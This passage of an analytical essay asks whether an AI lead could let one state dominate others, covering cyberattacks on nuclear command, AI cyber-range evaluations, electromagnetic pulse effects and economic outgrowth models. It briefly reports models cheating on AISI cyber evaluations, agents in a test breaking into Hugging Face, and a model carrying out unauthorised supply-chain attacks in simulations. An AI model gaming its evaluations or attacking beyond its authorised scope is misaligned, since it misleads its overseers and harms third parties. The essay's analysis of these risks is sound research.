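In the earlier example of 200 targets, each with a 99 per cent chance of destruction, *s* is 13 per cent. To raise *p* to 95 per cent, *q* has to be about 94 per cent. The interruption also has to last until the surviving weapons are destroyed. A second wave of warheads might reach surviving silos within an hour, but a submarine can stay hidden for months.

### Cyberattacks on Iran and Ukraine

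The best-known case of software causing physical damage is Stuxnet, a program the United States and Israel reportedly built to sabotage uranium enrichment in Iran. It destroyed roughly 1,000 of about 9,000 centrifuges at the Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. According to *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016), Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but patches defeated it within weeks of its discovery.

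Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz even though the control system there was not connected to the internet, so isolating a nuclear command system from the internet is not enough to guarantee its security. But Stuxnet could work slowly, because its designers only needed centrifuges to break more often than usual, while an attack on launch orders would have to work everywhere at a chosen moment. Stuxnet also had almost no effect on ordinary Iranians, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to disable.

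In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers in western Ukraine. The United States later identified the hackers as Russian military intelligence officers. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Russian missiles and drones have caused far longer blackouts since October 2022, so cyberattacks have been the weaker weapon even for disrupting Ukrainian society.

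The 2022 attack on the American satellite company Viasat is the closest public parallel to an attack on nuclear command, because it hit military communications as a war began. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, it disabled tens of thousands of modems there and elsewhere in Europe. A German company lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, though they kept generating power. Ukraine's army also used the network, but a Ukrainian cyber official later said it was mainly a backup. Commanders could still give orders by other means, and Ukraine's defence held.

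These incidents may understate what a state could do just before a nuclear first strike, when it would have no reason to hold back. Gartzke and Lindsay note that in Iran in 2010 and Ukraine in 2015, stronger states probed weaker victims for years and then showed restraint.

### What AI systems can do on test networks

AI could make such attacks faster and cheaper. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnetworks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The AI system starts without a password and has to complete 32 steps to take over the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that this would take people 20 hours. The other,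 "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps, according to *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*.

The table combines AISI's April results with those in its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Anthropic makes the Claude models and OpenAI makes GPT-5.5.

| Model | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed |
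|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never (average of 16 steps) | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts (average of 22 steps) | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent. AISI has also found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which makes scores harder to interpret. But models have clearly improved, since the best ones could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years before the first Mythos test. AISI expects that Mythos would have done better still with a larger computing budget.

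OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that company experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, and allowed it to direct up to 64 subordinate AI agents. After 29 hours it had broken into a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and it adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to go from restricted to privileged access on the operating system.

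Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the "Elite" category. OpenAI and Irregular tested different targets, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but they suggest that "hardened" covers a wide range of protection. As of early October 2026, AISI had not published completion rates for Astra on its two ranges.

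Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Offices, banks and hospitals use these every day, so the attacks are fairly strong evidence that AI will make it easier to disrupt a society, but much weaker evidence about nuclear command.

### From a test network to nuclear command

AISI gave the models access to the simulated network at the start, but an attacker would need a human agent, a tampered component or some other way into a military network that isn't connected to the internet. AISI's ranges also had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. Astra had its targets' source code, but nuclear command includes old and purpose-built equipment whose code an attacker may never see. For example, the American system for sending launch orders used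 eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

An attacker on a test range can also make many attempts. If it had to take over five separate networks on the first try, with a 60 per cent chance of success at each, it would take all five only 8 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance overall, it would need about a 99 per cent chance at each network.

AI systems so far seem worse at hiding than at breaking in. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of test networks that includes defences, found that leading systems set off decoy targets and left warning signals. On Irregular's shorter exercises, Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks but only 52 per cent of the time at evasion. In a real incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, but this doesn't show how well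 agents built for espionage could hide.

Nuclear command has weaknesses. Gartzke and Lindsay cite a 1979 review in which the US Air Force's Strategic Air Command described American warning and communications systems as "fragile". Two years later a Pentagon review concluded that the country could not guarantee that its leaders would survive an attack and stay connected to their forces. The United States has since added safeguards, but a 2015 audit still found "known capability gaps". American warning centres have also received false alarms from faulty components and from a training tape loaded into a live system by mistake. These accidents suggest that an intruder might be able to create a false attack warning deliberately.

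In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy calls cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, but he and Lalwani describe several obstacles. American nuclear command has redundancy, with more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and flying command posts. Some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct hit. States also use networks with different frequencies and software, and some equipment isn't digital. This variety matters as much as the number of networks, because a flaw in a component shared by every network could disable them all.

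The attacker also risks detection. It can't know when a crisis will come, so it has to stay inside the network for months or years. If defenders had a 2 per cent chance each month of finding a given intrusion, that intrusion would have a 62 per cent chance of surviving for two years, but the chance of five independent intrusions all surviving would be only 9 per cent. Finding one might also convince the victim that a first strike was coming.

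The attacker can't properly test its malware either. A trial on the real network could look like the start of a war, so the attacker has to test on a copy, which can be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. AI might build a more accurate copy than people could from the same stolen documents, but it can't include parts that the documents don't mention, such as a backup radio.

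Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack might still give the rest of a first strike more time. Even a short delay could matter against silos, because Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an American president would have about 14 minutes to decide whether to launch. Malware that disrupted the warning system for 15 minutes could leave the missiles in their silos when the warheads arrived. The same delay would make almost no difference to a submarine at sea.

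AI will also help defenders. The United States is already adding AI to the cybersecurity of its nuclear command, according to Scharre and Depp. Freely downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by only four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests, so a state behind in AI could soon search its own software with tools nearly as good as an attacker's. But finding a flaw in a military system is quicker than replacing the system, and the leading state might keep its best models secret. AI can also introduce new weaknesses. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, warns that governments have a limited understanding of the risks of adding AI to nuclear intelligence, targeting and decision support.

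### Secret access in a crisis

Gartzke and Lindsay argue that breaking into a rival's nuclear command could make war more likely, even if the attacker only wants insurance. A state can usually reveal its nuclear weapons without weakening them much. The Soviet Union paraded missiles through Red Square because a rival that saw them still couldn't stop them all. But revealing cyber access weakens it, because a detailed threat reveals what the victim needs to fix, and a vague threat looks like a bluff. They call this the cyber commitment problem.

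In the earlier case, the attacker needs to be more than 95 per cent sure of success. At first, both sides think a first strike has a 50 per cent chance of working. The attacker then secretly gains access that raises the chance to 97 per cent, so it has less reason to back down in a crisis. The victim still believes that only a reckless enemy would attack, so it doesn't back down either. If the attacker reveals its advantage to win a concession, the victim cuts off the access and the chance falls back to 50 per cent.

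The outcome depends on whether the attacker has actually got in, and on what the victim detects and can repair. The table below simplifies Gartzke and Lindsay's table of the possibilities. In the middle column, anything the victim detects is a false alarm.

| What the victim detects | No intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stable deterrence | War more likely |
| An intrusion it can't repair | Rival can bluff, or victim may fire early | Rival can coerce, or victim may fire early |
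| An intrusion it repairs | Growing hostility | Growing hostility |

Coercion works only briefly, because the victim can back out of any deal once it has repaired its network. Gartzke and Lindsay think the most dangerous pairs are unequal ones, such as the United States and North Korea, where the stronger state can break in and the weaker one may not notice. They consider the United States and Russia a safer pair because both are skilled at attack and defence. An AI lead as large as Aschenbrenner expects could make Russia or China as easy to penetrate as North Korea is now.

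The argument is a deduction that assumes nuclear rivals normally have a good idea of each other's strength. This assumption fits the superpowers of the late Cold War better than China, which relied for decades on its enemies' uncertainty. Gartzke and Lindsay also accept that suspecting a hidden intrusion may make a state more cautious. But there is some evidence that states want this kind of access. Gartzke and Lindsay describe Canopy Wing, an alleged American programme of the 1980s, known from documents an East German spy obtained. It included plans to jam Soviet communications just before an attack and to send false orders in computer-simulated voices.

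*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a 2023 study of wargames with 580 players, also provides some experimental support. It found that overconfidence in cyber weapons was more dangerous than players' worry about their own vulnerability. Overconfidence encouraged players to attack the other side's nuclear forces, while worry encouraged them to automate launch decisions or delegate them to commanders.

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear War*, a later essay from the Munk School, Lindsay writes that the difficulty of gaining covert control over nuclear command "cannot be overstated". But the danger arises even if a state only believes it has that control. AI could add to the danger by producing many apparent ways into a rival's command system that nobody can test. An AI agent might also go further than its operators intended. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised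 attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. If an agent overstepped in a similar way inside a rival's nuclear network, it could expose a spying operation and make it look like the start of a first strike.

### Retaliation without new orders

Even a complete loss of command need not prevent retaliation, because some states have prepared for such a loss. Each new British prime minister writes identical letters of last resort, one for each of the country's four missile submarines. A captain who concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the British state opens the letter and follows its instructions, which may be to retaliate, not to retaliate or to make the choice personally. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

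An attacker therefore can't learn what the letter says by breaking into a computer. The earlier inequality implies that even a small chance that the letter ordered a launch could make an attack not worth the risk. British crews can also fire without a code from shore, while American submarine crews need one. Blocking communications would be more useful against the American crews, although the United States keeps aircraft that can relay the order.

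Russia's Perimetr is a Soviet-era system also known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically if it determined that an attack had destroyed the national leadership. Former Soviet officers have described a less automatic system, in which a few officers in a deep bunker gained the authority to launch if leaders had switched the system on, sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the links to the General Staff had gone dead. To launch, they would fire rockets that flew over the country, broadcasting the launch order to the surviving missiles. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

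A first strike that cut the General Staff's communications could help meet the conditions for a Perimetr launch, so an attacker would also have to disable the sensors, the bunker and the command rockets. In the United States, President Eisenhower also prepared for a loss of command in the late 1950s by authorising some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. China is probably more exposed, because it has traditionally kept tight central control and still stores most of its warheads away from its missiles.

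These arrangements make a disarming attack much harder but increase the danger of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Some theorists have also considered automated retaliation as a way to coerce a rival.

### Electromagnetic pulse and the power grid

A nuclear explosion in space sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can reach every place in its line of sight. For a burst 400 kilometres up, that area has a radius of about 2,200 kilometres, large enough to cover most of the United States. The pulse has three phases. *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Randy Horton, 2019) gives their strength and likely effect on high-voltage power lines and substations.

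| Phase | Strength | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 50,000 volts per metre | Damage to electronics, sparks across insulators |
| Intermediate | 100 volts per metre | Similar to nearby lightning, no effect on the transmission system |
| Late | Tens of volts per kilometre | Voltage collapse, possible damage to transformers |

The early and late figures are for the worst location on the ground. The voltage from the late phase increases with the length of the wire, so even a field of 30 volts per kilometre puts 3,000 volts across a 100-kilometre power line.

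In the best-known test, Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific on 9 July 1962. In Honolulu, about 1,450 kilometres away, the electromagnetic pulse put out roughly 300 street lights, set off burglar alarms and damaged a telephone company's microwave link. Most of the city's lights stayed on, but an attack today could do more damage. The early pulse in Honolulu reached only about 5,600 volts per metre, a ninth of the worst case in the table, and Hawaii had short power lines and little modern electronics. A Soviet test over Kazakhstan that October disabled about 570 kilometres of telephone line.

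Congress set up a commission on the EMP threat in 2001. In its 2004 and 2008 reports, the commission warned that a single high-altitude explosion could cause cascading failures in electricity, communications, water and food supplies. In 2008 a congressman asked the commission's chairman, William Graham, about a scenario in which up to 90 per cent of Americans died within a year, and Graham said this was in the correct range. In its own tests, the commission found milder effects on some equipment. When it exposed 37 cars to simulated pulses, the most serious effect was that three running engines stopped. The estimate of mass death depends mostly on the assumption that the grid would stay down for many months.

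The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation, examined part of that assumption through three years of laboratory tests and computer modelling, using pulse scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory (EPRI, 2019). It estimated that the early pulse could damage or disrupt the digital devices that protect power lines at about 5 per cent of line ends, or about 15 per cent with a stronger pulse. According to Power Magazine's summary, a pulse could damage equipment and cause a regional voltage collapse, but the research didn't support the idea of a nationwide blackout lasting months or years.

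The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) objected that a government relying on EPRI's conclusions would leave the grid unprotected. The review grew out of a meeting of nearly 200 military, government, academic and industry specialists, according to OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019). EPRI states that more than 60 utilities supported its research. Their interest in a mild result deserves some weight because they might have to pay for protection. But EPRI also published ways to reduce the damage and did not call the threat harmless.

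The more important limitation is that EPRI studied only the transmission system. Horton said so in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, and added that a pulse "would hit everything", including power plants. The prediction of a long regional blackout therefore seems well supported, while a national collapse is possible but unproven. Even a national collapse would not stop nuclear retaliation, and it would leave a conqueror with a ruined country.

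### Would nuclear forces survive a pulse?

The pulse would be much less effective against nuclear forces, because many of them are designed to withstand it. A metal enclosure keeps out most of the early pulse if filters protect the cables and antennas that enter it. An American military standard for critical communications sites calls for shielding that weakens the field by a factor of about 10,000 over most of the relevant frequencies. That would reduce a field of 50,000 volts per metre to about 5. Silos and command bunkers use the same principle.

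Submarines at sea have natural protection. A radio wave entering seawater weakens to about 37 per cent of its strength over a distance, in metres, of roughly

*d* = 250/√*f*,

where *f* is the frequency in cycles per second. EPRI puts 99 per cent of the early pulse's energy between 10,000 and about 100 million cycles per second. At the lowest of these frequencies, *d* is 2.5 metres, so at a depth of 50 metres the field has fallen to about two billionths of its strength at the surface. Higher frequencies fade even faster. The late phase can penetrate much deeper, but at 30 volts per kilometre it would produce less than 5 volts along a 150-metre submarine.

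The radio stations and aircraft that send orders to submarines are more exposed. The 1979 and 1981 American reviews listed electromagnetic pulse among the threats to command links, and outsiders can't check how well each country has fixed the problem since. But sensors would detect a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which would signal the start of a nuclear war, and a government that still had working missiles would have a strong reason to fire them.

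AI does little to change the physics of shielding, but it could help an attacker predict which equipment would fail and help a defender design cheaper protection. It might matter more for non-nuclear devices, which affect a much smaller area than nuclear ones. In a 2012 American test, a missile carrying a microwave weapon shut down computers in buildings it flew past. Large numbers of autonomous drones could carry such devices to substations and data centres, but the devices would still have to get close to their targets and could not reach a deep bunker or a submerged submarine.

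A nuclear pulse may be more useful to a weaker state than to the leader in AI. Radiation from Starfish Prime damaged several satellites over the following months, including the American Telstar 1 and the British Ariel 1. A state that depended on thousands of radar satellites, 100,000 interceptors in orbit and data centres connected to an ordinary grid would have far more to lose from such an explosion than a rival without them.

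## Economic models of one country outgrowing the rest

A state might become dominant through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. If its economy grew much faster than all the others for long enough, it could outspend its rivals combined. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* considers whether AI could widen the gap between countries as the Industrial Revolution did, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. In two recent models, a lead in AI produces a growing economic lead under some conditions, while the countries behind catch up under others.

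### Growth that speeds up

Tom Davidson presents the simpler model in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. Davidson thinks AGI could change this once machines can do both mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to build more computers and robots, which would produce more output, so its growth would speed up as its economy got bigger. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

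His equation for a country's output is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is the starting output, *t* is the number of years, and *k* measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so an economy that doubles in size also grows twice as fast. Suppose that *k* is 0.01 and that two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's advantage |
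|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 times |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 times |
| 45 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 times |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 times |

The leader's output becomes infinite in year 50, which is impossible, so the equation can hold only until some resource or technology reaches its limit. The follower is on the same path, 50 years behind, so it will eventually catch up if the leader stops growing.

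Davidson also gives a more realistic example. At today's growth of about 3 per cent a year, a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than another's is 14 years ahead. If both economies later double every two years and the leader is still 14 years ahead, it is seven doublings ahead, so its economy is 128 times as large.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Countries that trade with each other tend to grow together, so Davidson compares trading blocs. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If every country got access to AGI at the same time, the countries that produce the other 75 per cent could trade among themselves and outgrow the United States. He concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest.

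On one view, a country that leads in AI could plausibly come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If AI multiplied American output by eight relative to everyone else's, the American share would rise from 25 to about 72 per cent. The same increase would take China from 20 per cent to two thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries, and during that time Britain could trade with a world economy many times its own size, buying materials and selling goods. A country that produced most of the world's output could not rely on foreign markets to the same extent.

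A bloc of countries could start closer to half of world output than a single country could. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 per cent, so the bloc would lose its majority if even Australia left. These figures appear to use market exchange rates. After adjusting for lower prices in countries such as China and India, the bloc's share is well under half.

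No country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips takes many steps in different countries, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch firm ASML knows before it could make them alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that had more than half of world output would keep that share, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely, or a trade deal in which the leader uses the threat of separation to get favourable terms.

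This reply depends on the split reducing everyone's output by the same proportion. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of world output. If its output falls to a third of its previous level while everyone else's falls to half, the two sides end up equal. A leader that depended on foreign chipmaking machines could lose its majority this way.

### Copying the leader

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that technology spreads to other countries. Copying a technology is easier than inventing it, which helps explain why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. AI has been easy to copy so far. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Davidson thinks that even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made such models much easier to reproduce. The announcement included a graph showing that o1 performed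 better when it used more computing power to answer. Competitors can also train their own models on the answers of any model they can buy access to, and they can take apart chips and robots to copy them.

Trade would spread the new technology further. An American AI company might have plenty of artificial engineers, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are in other countries. The company could earn a lot by having its AI tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, even if American companies have a big lead in AI. Those companies might still keep much of the profit.

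To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that made American companies richer. Davidson thinks that would take a large, coordinated effort and conflict with many American values. He suggests it might happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to control the economy, or if the United States and its allies extended their existing controls on AI chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. China could lead a similar bloc.

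But copying might be too slow to help. Suppose superintelligence lets the leader develop technology a hundred times faster than people can, while engineers elsewhere still need a year to take apart a new product and learn to make it. The product would be obsolete long before they finished. A laboratory run by AI would also have fewer employees for foreign spies to recruit. Rivals with good AI could copy much faster, so this argument is weaker if they are close behind the leader.

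### Who would be left behind next?

Even countries that could outgrow the rest might worry about setting a precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from splitting off. Members might also take the risk, or use AI to make commitments they couldn't break later.

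Davidson adds an argument about resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone else. If countries took space resources in proportion to their output, nobody's share would change, but a temporary lead could become permanent. A country with 90 per cent of world output might lose its lead on Earth once it ran out of new technology to discover, because the others could catch up by copying. If it had already claimed 90 per cent of the solar system, copying wouldn't be enough. He leaves open whether a country with, say, 60 per cent of output could take nearly everything. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but a country that powerful might ignore it.

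He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it tried hard to prevent diffusion. He is unsure whether it would try or succeed. He deliberately leaves out military factors, including the possibility that rivals would attack before they fell too far behind.

### RAND's model

Davidson's equation treats an economy as one number. Tobias Sytsma's more detailed model, in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), separates several kinds of lead. He defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead in AI that keeps growing by itself, so that no policy realistically open to the follower can restore the balance.

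The model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs. It tracks the gap between them in the quality of their technology (*x*), how widely they use AI (*z*), and the chips, data centres and energy available to run it (*h*). The gaps are differences in logarithms. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, and a gap of 1 means the leader is about 2.7 times ahead. After the leader's initial head start has faded, the equations in simplified notation are

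d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *βz*

d*z*/d*t* = *bz* + *ρx* − *τ*(*z* − *h*)

d*h*/d*t* = *ch* + *μy*.

The parameters *a*, *b* and *c* describe how each gap would change without the others. A negative value means the gap shrinks, for instance because the follower copies the leader. *β* is how much a country learns from using AI widely, *ρ* is how much better technology increases use, and *μ* is how much of an income lead (*y*) goes into more hardware. The term with *τ* applies only when the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware lead allows. In that case *h* also replaces *z* in the first equation, because a country can learn only from AI that it runs.

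Suppose hardware is plentiful and *a* and *b* are both −0.2, so each gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. Together, the gaps still grow if *βρ* exceeds *ab*, which is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.9, the product is 0.81 and the lead grows even though the follower copies quickly. A lead can therefore become decisive without AI directly improving itself.

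Sytsma looks at four cases, depending on whether hardware is scarce and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | Learning from use can widen the lead | The lead can widen if the leader's income buys hardware fast enough |
| Slow investment | The same, but the income gap opens more slowly | The lead can widen through a gradual build-up of hardware and capital |

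Scarce hardware makes it harder for the follower to catch up if the leader can use its extra income to buy hardware faster than the follower can, even if the scarcity also slows the leader. Slow investment delays the income gap but does not prevent it.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the right values for these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model many times with random values (a Monte Carlo method). Every value within a range was equally likely.

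| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technology gap's effect on itself (*a*) | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research becomes obsolete, and estimates of AI speeding up AI research |
| Deployment gap's effect on itself (*b*) | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| Hardware gap's effect on itself (*c*) | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
| Learning from use (*β*) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
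| Effect of technology on use (*ρ*) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Strength of hardware limits (*τ*) | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |
| Income lead turned into hardware (*μ*) | 0.003 to 0.1 | From today's spending on cloud computing to a wartime mobilisation |
| AI's productivity compared with a person's | 1 to 16 times | About four times the working hours and up to four times the efficiency |

He ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with fast or slow investment and a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Across all of them, the follower caught up or was catching up in about 21 per cent, and the lead was growing by itself in the other 79 per cent. That 79 per cent includes 28 per cent in which the leader's income had not reached 100 times the follower's by year 20, and in these runs the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich.

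The remaining 51 per cent reached a 100-fold gap, which is closer to what most people would call dominance. To open a gap that size in 20 years, the leader's economy has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. The gap reached 100-fold in 39 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and slow investment, and in 62 per cent of runs with a 24-month head start and fast investment.

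Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold income gap, 1,942 depended on *a* being positive, meaning that better AI helped the leader improve its AI faster and so widened the technology gap. Those runs took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold gap, and the other 82 took longer. Reinvestment in hardware was the main cause in 80 of those 82 runs, and learning from use in the other two.

The simulations are better evidence about which assumptions produce dominance than about how likely it is, because the results depend heavily on the range chosen for *a*. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have assumed self-reinforcing AI progress. Roughly 78 per cent of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only about 5 per cent of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who put the chance of self-reinforcing progress at 20 per cent, but accepted everything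 else in the model, would expect a 100-fold gap about 20 per cent of the time instead of 51 per cent.

An earlier RAND model also produced very fast growth only when AI did nearly all the research. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) found that by 2045, economies where AI agents made up at least 90 per cent of the research workforce could be growing 25 percentage points faster than economies that used AI only as a tool. Partial automation gave much smaller gains.

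### Can the follower still stop it?

Sytsma then asked what would have happened in the runs that reached a 100-fold gap if the follower had intervened once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and construction. The other, "ecosystem containment", makes it harder for the leader to sell its AI in other countries. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below 100-fold for the full 20 years.

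| Policy | Strength | Self-reinforcing AI progress | No self-reinforcing AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

With self-reinforcing progress, strong denial prevented a 100-fold gap about 25 per cent of the time if the follower acted early, compared with 12 per cent if it waited for the fivefold gap. When denial failed, it delayed the 100-fold gap by only 1.3 years on average.

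Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting strongly. His results support this when AI progress is self-reinforcing. When it isn't, strength seems to matter at least as much as timing, since strong denial still worked 93 per cent of the time at a fivefold gap and acting earlier made little difference to its success. However, that last column is based on only about 80 runs.

It is also unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could deny the leader chips and building materials, since export controls are easier to impose for the country that is ahead. The follower would need to control something the leader couldn't easily replace, as China does with some rare-earth metals.

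### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that AI can fully replace human labour. In Sytsma's model, total labour is the number of people plus the product of the number of AI workers and their productivity, so a country can keep adding labour without adding people. If some essential work still needed people, growth would slow. For example, if every product needed a fixed amount of each kind of work, and people had to do a tenth of it, output could rise at most tenfold however fast AI did the rest. In that case, automation alone couldn't give a country a 100-fold lead over one with no AI.

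Sytsma shows that a decisive advantage is still possible when AI is only an imperfect substitute for people. But he assumes that AI can still replace people reasonably well, and that people matter less and less as AI spreads. His result doesn't cover an economy in which some human work stays essential.

The model also has a constant rate of catching up, though a follower might copy more when it is further behind. Sytsma notes that if so, the lead would grow in fewer cases, and a gap that would have grown forever could instead become very large but finite. He assumes that AI systems stay under control, and he doesn't model alliances or military responses. These omissions matter for predictions about real countries, because a rival whose position worsens for 20 years may well do something drastic.

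### How large are today's leads?

Since 2023 Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index of AI capability. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. According to Stanford University's AI Index, however, the gap has "effectively closed", and American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025 (Business Today, 2026). In March 2026 the best American model led by 2.7 per cent.

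The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a small gap in test scores can still take months to close. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at irregular intervals. Estimates of the lag therefore depend on whether you compare a Chinese model with the American one just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth trend.

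Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show the same problem. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best ones have trailed closed models by four months on average, or by eight points on its index. But the frontier has been advancing by 14 points a year, so eight points is nearly seven months of progress. By either measure, countries without leading AI companies can get models that are only months behind the frontier, provided that developers keep releasing them and the countries have enough chips to run them.

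A lag of a few months matters more when economies are growing faster. The table assumes that two economies would otherwise be equal and that a lag in AI puts one the same number of months behind in output.

| Lag | 3% growth a year | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.01 times | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 7 months | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 5 times | 128 times |
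| 14 months | 1.04 times | 2.2 times | 25 times | About 16,000 times |

Davidson estimates that just after AGI, factories, robots and other physical capital would take about a year to double. At that speed, a seven-month lead makes an economy only 1.5 times as large. The lead becomes overwhelming only if doubling times fall to a month or so. Davidson thinks doubling within weeks may eventually be possible, but rivals would have some time to catch up before then.

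*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a post about the RAND report, notes that countries can converge in AI capability without converging in economic results, because one may have far more chips or use AI more widely. The United States produced 50 notable models to China's 30 in Stanford's latest count and attracted $285.9 billion in private AI investment, according to Caixin Global (2026). But China leads in robots and accounts for nearly 30 per cent of the world's manufacturing. If growth after AGI depends mostly on building machines, China could outgrow a United States with slightly better AI.

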